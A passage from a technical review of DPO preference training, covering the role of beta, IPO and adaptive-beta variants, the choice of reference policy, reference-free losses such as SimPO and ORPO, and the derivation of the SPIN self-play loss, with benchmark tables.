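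A small beta therefore weakens each push but lets the pushing go on for longer. Kruzhilov models the combined effect by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the derivative is smaller than some tolerance $\tau$, which depends on the noise in the gradients, the learning rate and the length of the run. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ equal to $\tau$ and solving for the gap gives

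$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If beta is below $2\tau$, the gradient is under the tolerance from the start, so the policy hardly moves. The final gap is largest when beta is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks as beta increases further.

To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, and kept the learning rate fixed while beta varied. Some of the results on held-out pairs were:

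| Beta | Average gap (nats) | KL divergence per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 0.02 |

The policy moved furthest at a beta of about 0.0025 to 0.003, and runs with a beta of 0.0005 and 0.2 ended almost equally close to the reference policy. If beta only set the strength of the KL penalty, the smallest value would have moved the policy furthest. The curve has the shape the formula predicts, but Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ from the same runs, so the position of the peak does not independently test the formula. The measured gaps are only about a third as large as the formula implies, and the policy clearly moved at a beta of 0.001, where the formula predicts no movement.

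### Learning rate, optimiser and stopping time

Under SGD, the update from a pair scales with learning rate × beta × weight, so the pair stops having much effect when this product becomes small compared with the noise. Two runs with the same learning rate × beta should therefore stop at about the same weight, and so at about the same margin and loss. The run with the smaller beta needs a larger gap to reach that margin.

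Kruzhilov ran this comparison on UltraFeedback. One run had a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other had double the beta and half the learning rate. From the end of the first epoch, their validation losses never differed by more than 0.005, yet the first run's policy was about three times as far from the reference policy in KL divergence. Their win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. On another dataset, the losses matched less closely, differing by up to 0.03.

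Most developers train language models with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradients. A constant factor such as beta scales both the step and this measure, so it cancels. Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation fails only for betas of around $10^{-5}$ or less, far below the usual range. But AdamW does not cancel the beta inside the weight, because the weight differs between pairs, so beta still determines which pairs contribute most to the average and which contribute almost nothing.

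The effect of beta depends on when training stops. While the gaps are small compared with $1/\beta$, every pair has a weight near 0.5, and under AdamW beta makes almost no difference. At a gap of 5 nats, the weight is 0.488 with beta at 0.01 and 0.475 with beta at 0.02. A short run with a low learning rate may end before beta has much effect, in which case the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves.

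Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by beta and subtracting a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

This loss has the same minimum as DPO's, but its first gradient is the same for every beta, so the learning rate alone sets the size of the initial step. As beta approaches zero, the loss becomes $-\Delta/2$, which is linear and never saturates. With matched learning rates, the two losses trained almost identical policies, and Kruzhilov does not present the change as an improvement over well-tuned DPO. The change makes beta and the learning rate easier to tune separately.

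### Certain labels and Identity Preference Optimisation

The ideal gap is finite only if the preference is uncertain. If one response wins every comparison, its log-odds are infinite, and dividing them by beta still gives an infinite gap. With beta at 0.1, the loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 50 nats and 0.000045 at 100 nats. With beta at 0.5, it takes the same values at 10 and 20 nats. In both cases, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. Beta then affects how quickly the gap grows but doesn't set a finite value at which it stops.

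If one response in each pair is always preferred and the policy can be any distribution, the loss approaches its lower limit as the probability of the rejected response goes to zero, however likely that response was under the reference policy. With finite rewards, the optimum of the KL-regularised objective never gives zero probability to a response that the reference policy can produce. The loss therefore no longer imposes the KL penalty from which it was derived.

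Azar and colleagues first made this argument. Rho (2025) recounts it in *Margin Adaptive DPO* and notes that the problem is most serious for finite datasets. Most pairs have a single label, so the observed preference is 100% even if only 75% of people would agree with it. In self-play, labels based on provenance are certain by design.

One remedy is a variant called cDPO, in which each label has an assumed probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. The most extreme log-odds are then $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 10% and beta is 0.1, the gap has a finite target of 22 nats.

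Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), the remedy that Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

IPO's target gap is $1/(2\beta)$, which is 50 nats at a beta of 0.01, 5 nats at 0.1 and 1 nat at 0.5. If a pair overshoots the target, IPO's gradient pushes the gap back down, whereas DPO's gradient only shrinks as the gap grows. Beta therefore still limits the gap under IPO when every label is certain. If raters disagree, the optimal gap is $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})/\beta$, where $p$ is the fraction who prefer the chosen response. At $p = 0.75$ and a beta of 0.1, this is 2.5 nats, compared with about 11 under DPO.

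Beta affects the gradient differently in DPO and IPO. At the start of training, IPO's gradient has size $1/\beta$, so a smaller beta makes it larger. With beta at 0.1, the gradient is 10 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO. A developer who switched from DPO to IPO under SGD and kept the other settings would start with steps 200 times as large.

IPO's finite target is the same for every pair that has only one label. The target margin of one half corresponds to a preference of 62%, so IPO exaggerates weaker preferences and understates stronger ones. Rho considers this too rigid, and published comparisons mostly favour DPO. In results that Lee and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark study, IPO scored 20.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 26.8 when training started from a Mistral model. With a Llama 3 model, the scores were 35.6 and 40.3. IPO was slightly ahead on another benchmark, MT-Bench. DPO's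 unlimited target may do little harm in practice because training usually stops long before the gaps become extreme.

### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

DPO sums log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, but some recipes divide the sum by the number of tokens. SimPO, a method without a reference policy, does this. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

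where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin that the chosen response has to exceed. The same division can be applied to the log-ratios in DPO.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them changes the scale of beta. If both responses have 200 tokens, a beta of 5 on averages has the same effect on the margin as a beta of 0.025 on sums. A recipe that averages with a beta of 5 may therefore allow more movement away from the reference policy than one that sums with a beta of 0.1. The conversion factor depends on response length, so no single factor works for all responses.

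Whether the log-ratios are summed or averaged over tokens also changes how response length affects the loss. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 150, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02 nats relative to the reference policy. The summed log-ratios are 6 and 3, so the gap grows by 3 nats even though the policy has not learned to distinguish the responses. The averaged log-ratios are both 0.02, so the gap stays at zero. Summing gives longer responses larger log-ratios, so a pair can reach saturation through length alone.

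The betas in the rest of this section all apply to sums.

### Sweeps over beta

The DPO paper's default beta of 0.1 became the usual choice. Zephyr and Tulu 2, two well-known open chat models from 2023, were both trained with it. *MixDPO* (2026) calls it a common default, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) lists 0.1, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, as the standard choice.

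Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether it was a good one. They started from the 7-billion-parameter supervised models behind Zephyr and Tulu 2 and used each as its own reference policy. They followed Zephyr's recipe of three epochs on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, but chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers to about 800 instructions with its own. The scores below are win rates in per cent, corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. The last two columns show how often the trained policy gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one on held-out pairs.

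| Beta | Mistral-7B score | Tulu-2-7B score | Mistral-7B ranks correctly | Tulu-2-7B ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 70.4% | 68.0% |

The best beta was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, a tenth and a fifth of the default 0.1. At 0.01, Tulu 2 was worse than before DPO, and at 0.005 its output broke down. Small differences in the table probably mean little, because the published Zephyr model scored 13.42, 0.6 below the new run, even though both were trained with a beta of 0.1.

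The ranking columns show that the implicit reward ranked between 72% and 78% of the pairs correctly at every beta, so all the runs had learned roughly the same preferences. But only those with a small beta had gaps large enough to overcome the reference policy's initial preference for the rejected response. The models with the highest ranking accuracy were also the ones that deteriorated. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller beta caused extreme probability changes in more tokens, which they suspect makes the model unstable.

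The effect of beta also depends on how much the chosen and rejected responses differ in quality. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, where the two responses are often similar. When they raised beta from 0.1 to 0.5, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with ones generated by a supervised model, a higher beta improved the win rate. They attribute this to overfitting on easy pairs, which a high beta limits. The result is directly relevant to self-play because SPIN builds its pairs in the same way. However, the models were small and old, and Wu and colleagues did not retrain them over several rounds.

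Results from more recent models are less tidy. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6, added further settings for some sizes, and scored the results on eleven benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting would beat the worst in about 84% of chat comparisons, and the worst settings left the model worse than it was before this training.

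On Dolci, the preference data from the Olmo 3 project, a beta of 0.01 gave the best average over all benchmarks at every model size. On UltraFeedback, the best beta was 0.04 for every model except the smallest. For the two largest models, of the nine settings tested on both datasets, the best on Dolci was the worst on UltraFeedback, and vice versa. These betas were the lowest and highest tested, so the best value may be below 0.01 for Dolci and above 0.04 for UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback runs had only 469 updates, compared with about 2,031 for Dolci, which might explain part of the difference. Each setting had a single training run.

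The Qwen3 models did best with the lowest beta, whereas Wu and colleagues recommend a high beta for pairs that differ widely in quality. Many Dolci pairs presumably differ in this way, because the chosen responses came from a much larger model. The UltraFeedback result also differs from the earlier sweep, in which betas of 0.01 and 0.02 were best on the same data. A good beta seems to depend on the model, the data and the learning rate together, and no simple rule predicts it.

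Validation loss is no substitute for testing the models. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest validation loss, its chat results were on average 62% of the way from the best setting to the worst. Validation loss was also unreliable among runs with the same beta, where the correlation between low loss and good results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five sizes. Short trial runs were more useful, since the ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. Mahadik and colleagues recommend tuning beta and the learning rate together on the actual model and data.

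There is less evidence on training in rounds. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares three betas over three rounds of online training. Results improved from the first round to the third with all three, and the middle value, 0.03, gave the best final results. The method adds an exploration term to the loss, so 0.03 may not be the best choice for plain DPO. Over repeated rounds, how far the policy moves in total also depends on whether the reference policy changes.

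### Adaptive beta

If the best beta depends on the data, it might help to vary it during training. β-DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, sets a new value for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the starting value, usually 0.1, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. The average margin in the batch is $\bar{M}$, and $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches. Batches with large margins get a higher beta. The method also filters out pairs with unusual margins. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, β-DPO scored 43.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3 for DPO.

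Rho points out that the formula can produce a negative beta. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a batch whose average margin is 3 below $M_0$ would get a beta of −0.05, and training would then favour the rejected responses.

ε-DPO, from Lee and colleagues, adjusts beta for each pair. It estimates how strongly the policy would favour the chosen response if it had been trained with a slightly smaller or larger beta, and moves in the direction that favours the chosen response more:

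$$\tilde\beta = \begin{cases}\beta/(1+\varepsilon) & \text{if a smaller beta separates the pair better}\\ \beta/(1-\varepsilon) & \text{if a larger beta separates the pair better}\\ \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The estimate needs no extra training. Dividing beta by $1+\varepsilon$ multiplies the optimal policy's log-ratios by $1+\varepsilon$, apart from a constant for each prompt. The program can therefore approximate the neighbouring policies by enlarging or shrinking the difference between the current policy and the reference policy at each token. The average of the adjusted values becomes the starting beta for the next batch. On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO raised the score from DPO's 26.8 to 35.6 for a Mistral model and from 40.3 to 46.4 for Llama 3. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the gains were smaller, at 0.9 and 4.1 points. Lee and colleagues took the DPO scores from earlier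 publications.

The two methods tend to make opposite choices. β-DPO raises beta when margins are large, while Lee and colleagues found that ε-DPO raises it mainly for pairs with small margins. The methods differ because they emphasise different effects of beta. Wu and colleagues treat a high beta as a strong penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which makes updates cautious. Lee and colleagues note that a high beta also enlarges the gradient, so pairs that the model separates poorly get more weight. AdamW can't cancel this effect, because pairs in the same batch have different betas. Both methods outscored DPO, so the benchmark gains alone are weak support for either explanation.

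Margin-adaptive DPO (MADPO), Rho's method, leaves beta fixed and changes the weight of each pair instead. It first trains a separate reward model to estimate the reward difference $r$ between the two responses. The weights are chosen so that, for pairs with a small difference, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\Delta^* = c(|r|)\;r$$

The weights increase the target for close pairs, where the factor $c$ is above 1, and reduce it for easy pairs, where $c$ is below 1. A factor of 4 has the same effect on the target as dividing beta by 4. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarise Reddit posts and had a language model compare the summaries. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO, 65 to 68 points against IPO and 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Most of the gain came from amplifying the close pairs.

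MADPO needs a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid. Its formula also assumes that raters sometimes disagree about a pair. If a pair has only one label, the weight multiplies the pair's whole loss by a constant, so the ideal gap is still infinite.

None of these methods removes the need for tuning. β-DPO adds $\alpha$ and its filter settings, ε-DPO adds $\varepsilon$, and MADPO adds four parameters for the shape of $c$. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes β-DPO and ε-DPO as reducing sensitivity to such settings without eliminating it.

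## What does the reference policy do, and which model should fill the role?

The reference policy is the baseline from which DPO measures change. It is usually the SFT model, but a stronger model sometimes works better, and some methods use no reference.

### The zero point of the implicit reward

If training has left a response's probability unchanged, its implicit reward is zero, however likely or unlikely the response is. To see what this means for a pair, let $G$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under a single model. The margin is then

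$$m = \beta\,(G_\theta - G_{\text{ref}})$$

$G_\theta$ changes as the policy trains, while $G_{\text{ref}}$ is constant for each pair. In the worked pair, $G_{\text{ref}}$ is −10 and $G_\theta$ is −5, so the margin at a beta of 0.1 is 0.5, as before.

A different reference could reverse the result, because the implicit reward depends on both the trained policy and the reference. If another reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −55 and the rejected one −56, $G_{\text{ref}}$ would be +1. The same trained policy would then have a margin of −0.6, and its loss on the pair would be 1.04 instead of 0.47.

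Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of the improbability that is unrelated to a text's quality. A long response, or one full of rare names, has a low log-probability under both models, and most of this cancels in the log-ratio.

### When reward and probability disagree

The finished model generates text from its own probabilities, without the reference policy. A chosen response can therefore have a higher implicit reward than the rejected one and still be less likely to be generated. In the worked pair, it is 5 nats less likely.

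The implicit reward and the model's probabilities often rank a pair differently. In the beta sweep by Liu and colleagues, Mistral-7B's implicit reward ranked 71.8% of held-out pairs correctly at a beta of 0.1, while its probabilities ranked 49.5% correctly, so at least 22% of the pairs had the right reward order and the wrong probability order. At a beta of 0.005, the figures were 76.6% and 70.4%. Length explains only part of the disagreement. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared average log-probabilities per token, which adjusts for length, and still found the wrong order in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly.

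Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how far the loss has to fall before the probabilities are in the right order. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by $c$ nats, the log-ratio gap has to reach $c$, which happens when the loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$:

| Reference favours the rejected response by | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.5 |
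|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.313 |
| 10 nats | 0.644 | 0.313 | 0.0067 |
| 50 nats | 0.474 | 0.0067 | about $10^{-11}$ |

The loss on every pair starts at 0.693. With beta at 0.1, the loss on the worked pair has fallen to 0.474, but it must fall below 0.313 before the policy favours the chosen response. If the reference favoured the rejected response by 50 nats, the loss would have to fall almost to zero. A gap of that size is not extreme for two responses of several hundred tokens.

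The optimal policy would rank pairs much more accurately than real models do. Chen and colleagues calculated that the optimum for the DPO-trained Zephyr model would rank 90% to 100% of the pairs in one dataset correctly, depending on beta. The real model ranked 42% correctly, or 54% with log-probabilities averaged over tokens. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to occur because training stops well before the optimum. In their own run with Pythia-2.8B, by the time validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap on pairs that were already in the right order.

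A model with low ranking accuracy can still write well. The probability of one text is weak evidence of what a model usually produces, and a good response in an unfamiliar style may stay improbable. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later, as the parameters moved further from the reference, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. They also trained models with the reference term multiplied by factors from 0 to 2, and found that accuracy and win rate moved together when the factor was large. A strong reference thus makes wrong rankings harder to correct, but it also seems to protect text quality.

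### Why the SFT model is the usual choice

When training starts from the reference policy, every pair has the same initial weight. With any other reference, the initial weights depend on how the two models differ. If beta is 0.1 and the starting policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 30 nats above the reference's, the pair begins with a weight of 0.047 and has little effect on training.

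The other reason is that the reference policy should be close to the distribution that produced the data. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference policy generates both responses, and people label them before training. Developers usually prefer to reuse a public dataset, whose responses came from another model. If the SFT model that generated those responses is available, Rafailov and colleagues advise using it as the reference. If not, they advise fine-tuning a substitute on the chosen responses to bring the reference closer to the data's distribution.

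This extra fine-tuning makes the model assign higher probability to text like that in the dataset, but it doesn't teach the model which response is better. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses also rose, sometimes above those of the chosen ones. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning did not significantly improve ranking accuracy.

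If the reference does not match the data, $G_{\text{ref}}$ may reflect style more than quality. If the rejected response resembles the reference model's writing and the chosen one does not, $G_{\text{ref}}$ is very negative, and the push on the pair fades too soon. If the styles are reversed, $G_{\text{ref}}$ is large and positive, but the pair still starts with a weight of 0.5, so training widens a gap that was already in the right direction.

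A better reference reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues computed $G_{\text{ref}}$ on the UltraFeedback training pairs for three versions of Llama 3 8B. Even the best, which had already gone through preference training, favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. Their method, HyPO, replaces $G_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative:

$$m_{\text{HyPO}} = \beta\,\big(G_\theta - \max(0,\,G_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

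For the worked pair, this changes the margin from 0.5 to −0.5 and the weight from 0.378 to 0.622, so training continues to push the policy towards the preferred response. With all other settings the same, HyPO raised the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response had the higher probability from 55.9% to 60.4%. Its responses also won 56% of direct comparisons with DPO's. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference is right, HyPO pushes the policy harder towards the mistake than DPO does.

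### Stronger reference models

If the reference limits how far the policy can move, a better model in that role might raise the limit. Liu and colleagues tested this with the same two 7-billion-parameter models as in their beta sweep. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, with the best beta in brackets:

| Reference policy | Mistral-7B after DPO | Tulu-2-7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model itself | 16.25 (0.01) | 10.46 (0.02) |
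| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 (1.0) | 7.85 (1.0) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 (0.01) | 11.17 (1.0) |

Both new references were much stronger than the starting models, scoring 20.55 (Mistral) and 34.40 (Llama 3), but each helped only one of the two starting models. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 scored below the 8.50 it had before DPO, and its output broke down at betas of 0.1 or less.

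Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference has to be compatible with the model in training, probably by having a similar architecture or pre-training data. Mistral-7B did best with a reference from its own family, and Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2, did best with Llama 3. The two models can use different tokenizers, as Llama 2 and Llama 3 do, because the loss uses only the log-probability of the whole response. The evidence for the compatibility condition comes from four combinations on one benchmark, and they know of no reliable way to measure compatibility in advance.

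The best beta was also far higher with a suitable strong reference, at 1.0 instead of 0.01 or 0.02. The formula for the margin suggests why. With beta at 1, a pair has a weight of 0.993 when the policy's gap is 5 nats below the reference's, and 0.007 when it is 5 nats above. Training therefore widens the policy's gap on each pair until it roughly matches the reference's, and then stops. When the reference is the starting model, the gaps match from the beginning, so a high beta keeps the policy where it is. A high beta with a better model as the reference makes the policy imitate that model on these pairs.

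The scores fit this explanation. With the Mistral reference and a beta of 10, Mistral-7B still improved from 7.57 to 18.74. Its best score, 20.25, was no higher than the reference's 20.55. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, so a developer could have used the reference instead.

Yuan and colleagues also found evidence for using a reference from the same family. When they replaced HyPO's default reference with a preference-trained model of the same architecture, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 29.3 to 34.7 for a Llama 3 SFT model and from 45.3 to 49.5 for Llama 3 Instruct.

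A developer who can't decide between reference models could use several. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a loss that is a weighted average of the DPO losses against each reference model.

### Narrow and distilled references

A model can also be a poor reference because it gives almost no probability to some good responses. This is a particular concern with distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that distillation preserves common behaviour but loses rare behaviour, so developers should do preference training before distillation.

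The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a large enough reward can compensate for a low starting probability. Suppose a good response is ten billion times less likely than a mediocre one under the reference policy, a difference of 23 nats. To become equally likely, the good response needs a reward advantage of 2.3 if beta is 0.1, or 23 if beta is 1.

Cha and Cho describe two obstacles to reaching such a response in practice. It will almost never appear in data sampled from a policy close to the reference. If it does appear as a chosen response, the DPO gradient can vanish before the policy has learned to produce it. When the policy starts at the reference, the gradient's weight is 0.5 and shrinks only as training proceeds, whereas Cha and Cho describe a gradient that is tiny from the outset. For example, if the reference gives the good response a log-probability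 50 nats below that of the rejected one, then at a beta of 0.1 the weight has fallen to 0.076 by the time training has closed half the gap.

The first experiment used points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution had eight clusters, a broad model covered up to six, and a distilled model covered three or four. Training was meant to concentrate the model's output on one chosen cluster. Over 20 runs per setting, training the broad model before distilling it gave higher and more consistent rewards than the reverse order, with both DPO and reinforcement learning. A second experiment used a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 language model and a 135-million-parameter distilled version. Training before distillation again gave a higher reward, although with DPO the reverse order covered slightly more of the full distribution.

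These results support the recommended order, but they do not isolate the effect of the reference. In each case, the broad model was both the reference and the model being trained, and it was also larger. A test that changed only the reference would be more informative. The language models were also very small, and they generated all their text from the one-word prompt "The".

### Training without a reference

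The simplest way to remove the reference is to delete $G_{\text{ref}}$ from the margin, which is equivalent to using a reference that gives every response the same probability. The worked pair would then start with a weight of 0.731 instead of 0.5, and the weight would stay above 0.5 until the chosen response became more likely than the rejected one.

Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to maximising the reward plus beta times the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, so the policy no longer has a particular model to stay close to. In their test on Mistral-7B, this loss scored 12.84 at its best beta, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its responses were about twice as long. Using the probability of the response without its prompt as the reference scored 13.63. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* removes the reference in a self-play method called T-SPIN.

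More successful methods replace the reference with something else. SimPO uses log-probabilities averaged per token and a fixed margin $\gamma$, so all pairs share one zero point instead of each having its own as in DPO. With typical values of 2 for beta and 1 for $\gamma$, a pair's weight falls below one half once the chosen response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by 0.5 nats per token.

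In SimPO, dividing by length partly replaces the reference policy. When Meng and colleagues removed this division, Mistral-7B's score fell from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's 15.1, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Setting $\gamma$ to zero instead reduced the score to 16.8. The SimPO loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, but Meng and colleagues found that it stayed reasonably close anyway. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pre-trained models, and accept that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the text degenerates.

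ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, combines SFT and preference training in one stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right)$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric averages of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the preference term is $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$ before multiplying by $\lambda$. The SFT term stabilises training in place of the reference by keeping the probability of the chosen response high.

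Hong and colleagues reported that a Mistral model trained with ORPO scored 12.20 on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of the 10.99 scored by Zephyr, which was trained with DPO. But the ORPO model used a cleaned version of the data. With the original version it scored 11.33, and the standard error of each score was about 1 point. Zephyr also used a beta of 0.1. When Liu and colleagues lowered beta to 0.01, DPO scored 16.25, compared with 14.7 for ORPO on the length-corrected version of the benchmark. ORPO's lead over DPO therefore seems to have depended on a poorly chosen beta.

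SimPO's lead is harder to dismiss. Meng and colleagues tuned each method they compared, and Yuan and colleagues later repeated the comparison with two betas and two learning rates for DPO. The length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Starting model | DPO, Meng | SimPO, Meng | DPO, Yuan | SimPO, Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 15.1 | 21.5 | 22.6 | 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 35.1 | 38.4 |
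| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 18.2 | 22.0 | 24.3 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 |

SimPO scored higher in all eight comparisons. But on the first model, DPO scored higher in the later experiments than SimPO had in the earlier ones, so details of training and testing can matter more than the choice of loss. On a larger, 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, Yuan and colleagues found that SimPO had the higher length-corrected score, 52.1 to 50.4, but the lower Arena-Hard score, 33.9 to 35.5.

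A wider hyperparameter search found no method that clearly beat DPO, and some did worse. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave every method the same separate SFT stage, added a beta to ORPO, which lacks one, and tried at least six betas and four learning rates. Performance depended most on whether a loss compared the two responses with each other or scored each one separately, while using a reference made little difference. This is the best evidence that much of the reported advantage of reference-free losses comes from uneven tuning, though it covers only fixed datasets, not training in rounds.

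### The cost of a second model

The doubling of memory that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes to DPO's reference model applies only to the model weights. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, and a reference of the same size takes up another 140. Training needs far more memory than this because the optimiser stores several further numbers for every parameter it updates, but a frozen reference needs none of them. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on eight H100 processors and found that SimPO, which has no reference model, used only about 10% less memory and took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation.

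A developer can avoid keeping the reference model in memory during training by computing and storing its two log-probabilities for each pair in advance. This works because neither the reference nor the dataset changes during the run. In self-play, the developer has to repeat this step every round because each round produces new responses.

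## What does the loss learn when the rejected responses come from an earlier policy?

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) uses dataset responses as the chosen responses and the previous round's policy's responses as the rejected ones. Minimising the DPO loss on these pairs moves the policy towards the dataset's distribution, whether or not the dataset's responses are better. Beta also takes on a different meaning, because if training solved each round exactly, 1/beta would be the size of the step towards that distribution.

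### From a two-player game to the DPO formula

Chen and colleagues, who introduced SPIN, derive its loss from a game. The main player is a function $f$ that should score dataset responses higher than responses from the previous policy, $\pi_t$. The opponent is a policy that should generate high-scoring responses.

Let $y$ be a dataset response, drawn from the target distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$, and let $y'$ be a response from $\pi_t$. The main player minimises

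$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$$

Chen and colleagues also consider the simpler choice $\ell(z) = -z$, which maximises the average difference in scores. That loss has no lower limit, so training could push the scores of the policy's responses towards minus infinity. The logistic loss flattens out as the difference grows.

The opponent then maximises its average score, minus beta times its KL divergence from $\pi_t$. This is the KL-regularised objective of RLHF with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference policy, so the solution has the familiar form:

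$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x,y)/\beta}$$

A developer could train $f$ as a separate network and find $\pi_{t+1}$ with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues avoid both by considering only scoring functions of the form

$$f(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

If we put this into the formula for $\pi_{t+1}$, beta and $\pi_t$ cancel and $\pi_\theta$ is left. The model that best separates the two sources is therefore already the opponent for the next round. As Zeng and colleagues point out, this choice also guarantees that the network can represent the opponent's best policy, which would not be true of an arbitrary scoring function. The two steps become one loss:

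$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss, with $\pi_t$ as both the reference policy and the source of the rejected response. The full algorithm is:

1. Start with a supervised model, $\pi_0$, and a dataset of prompts with example responses.
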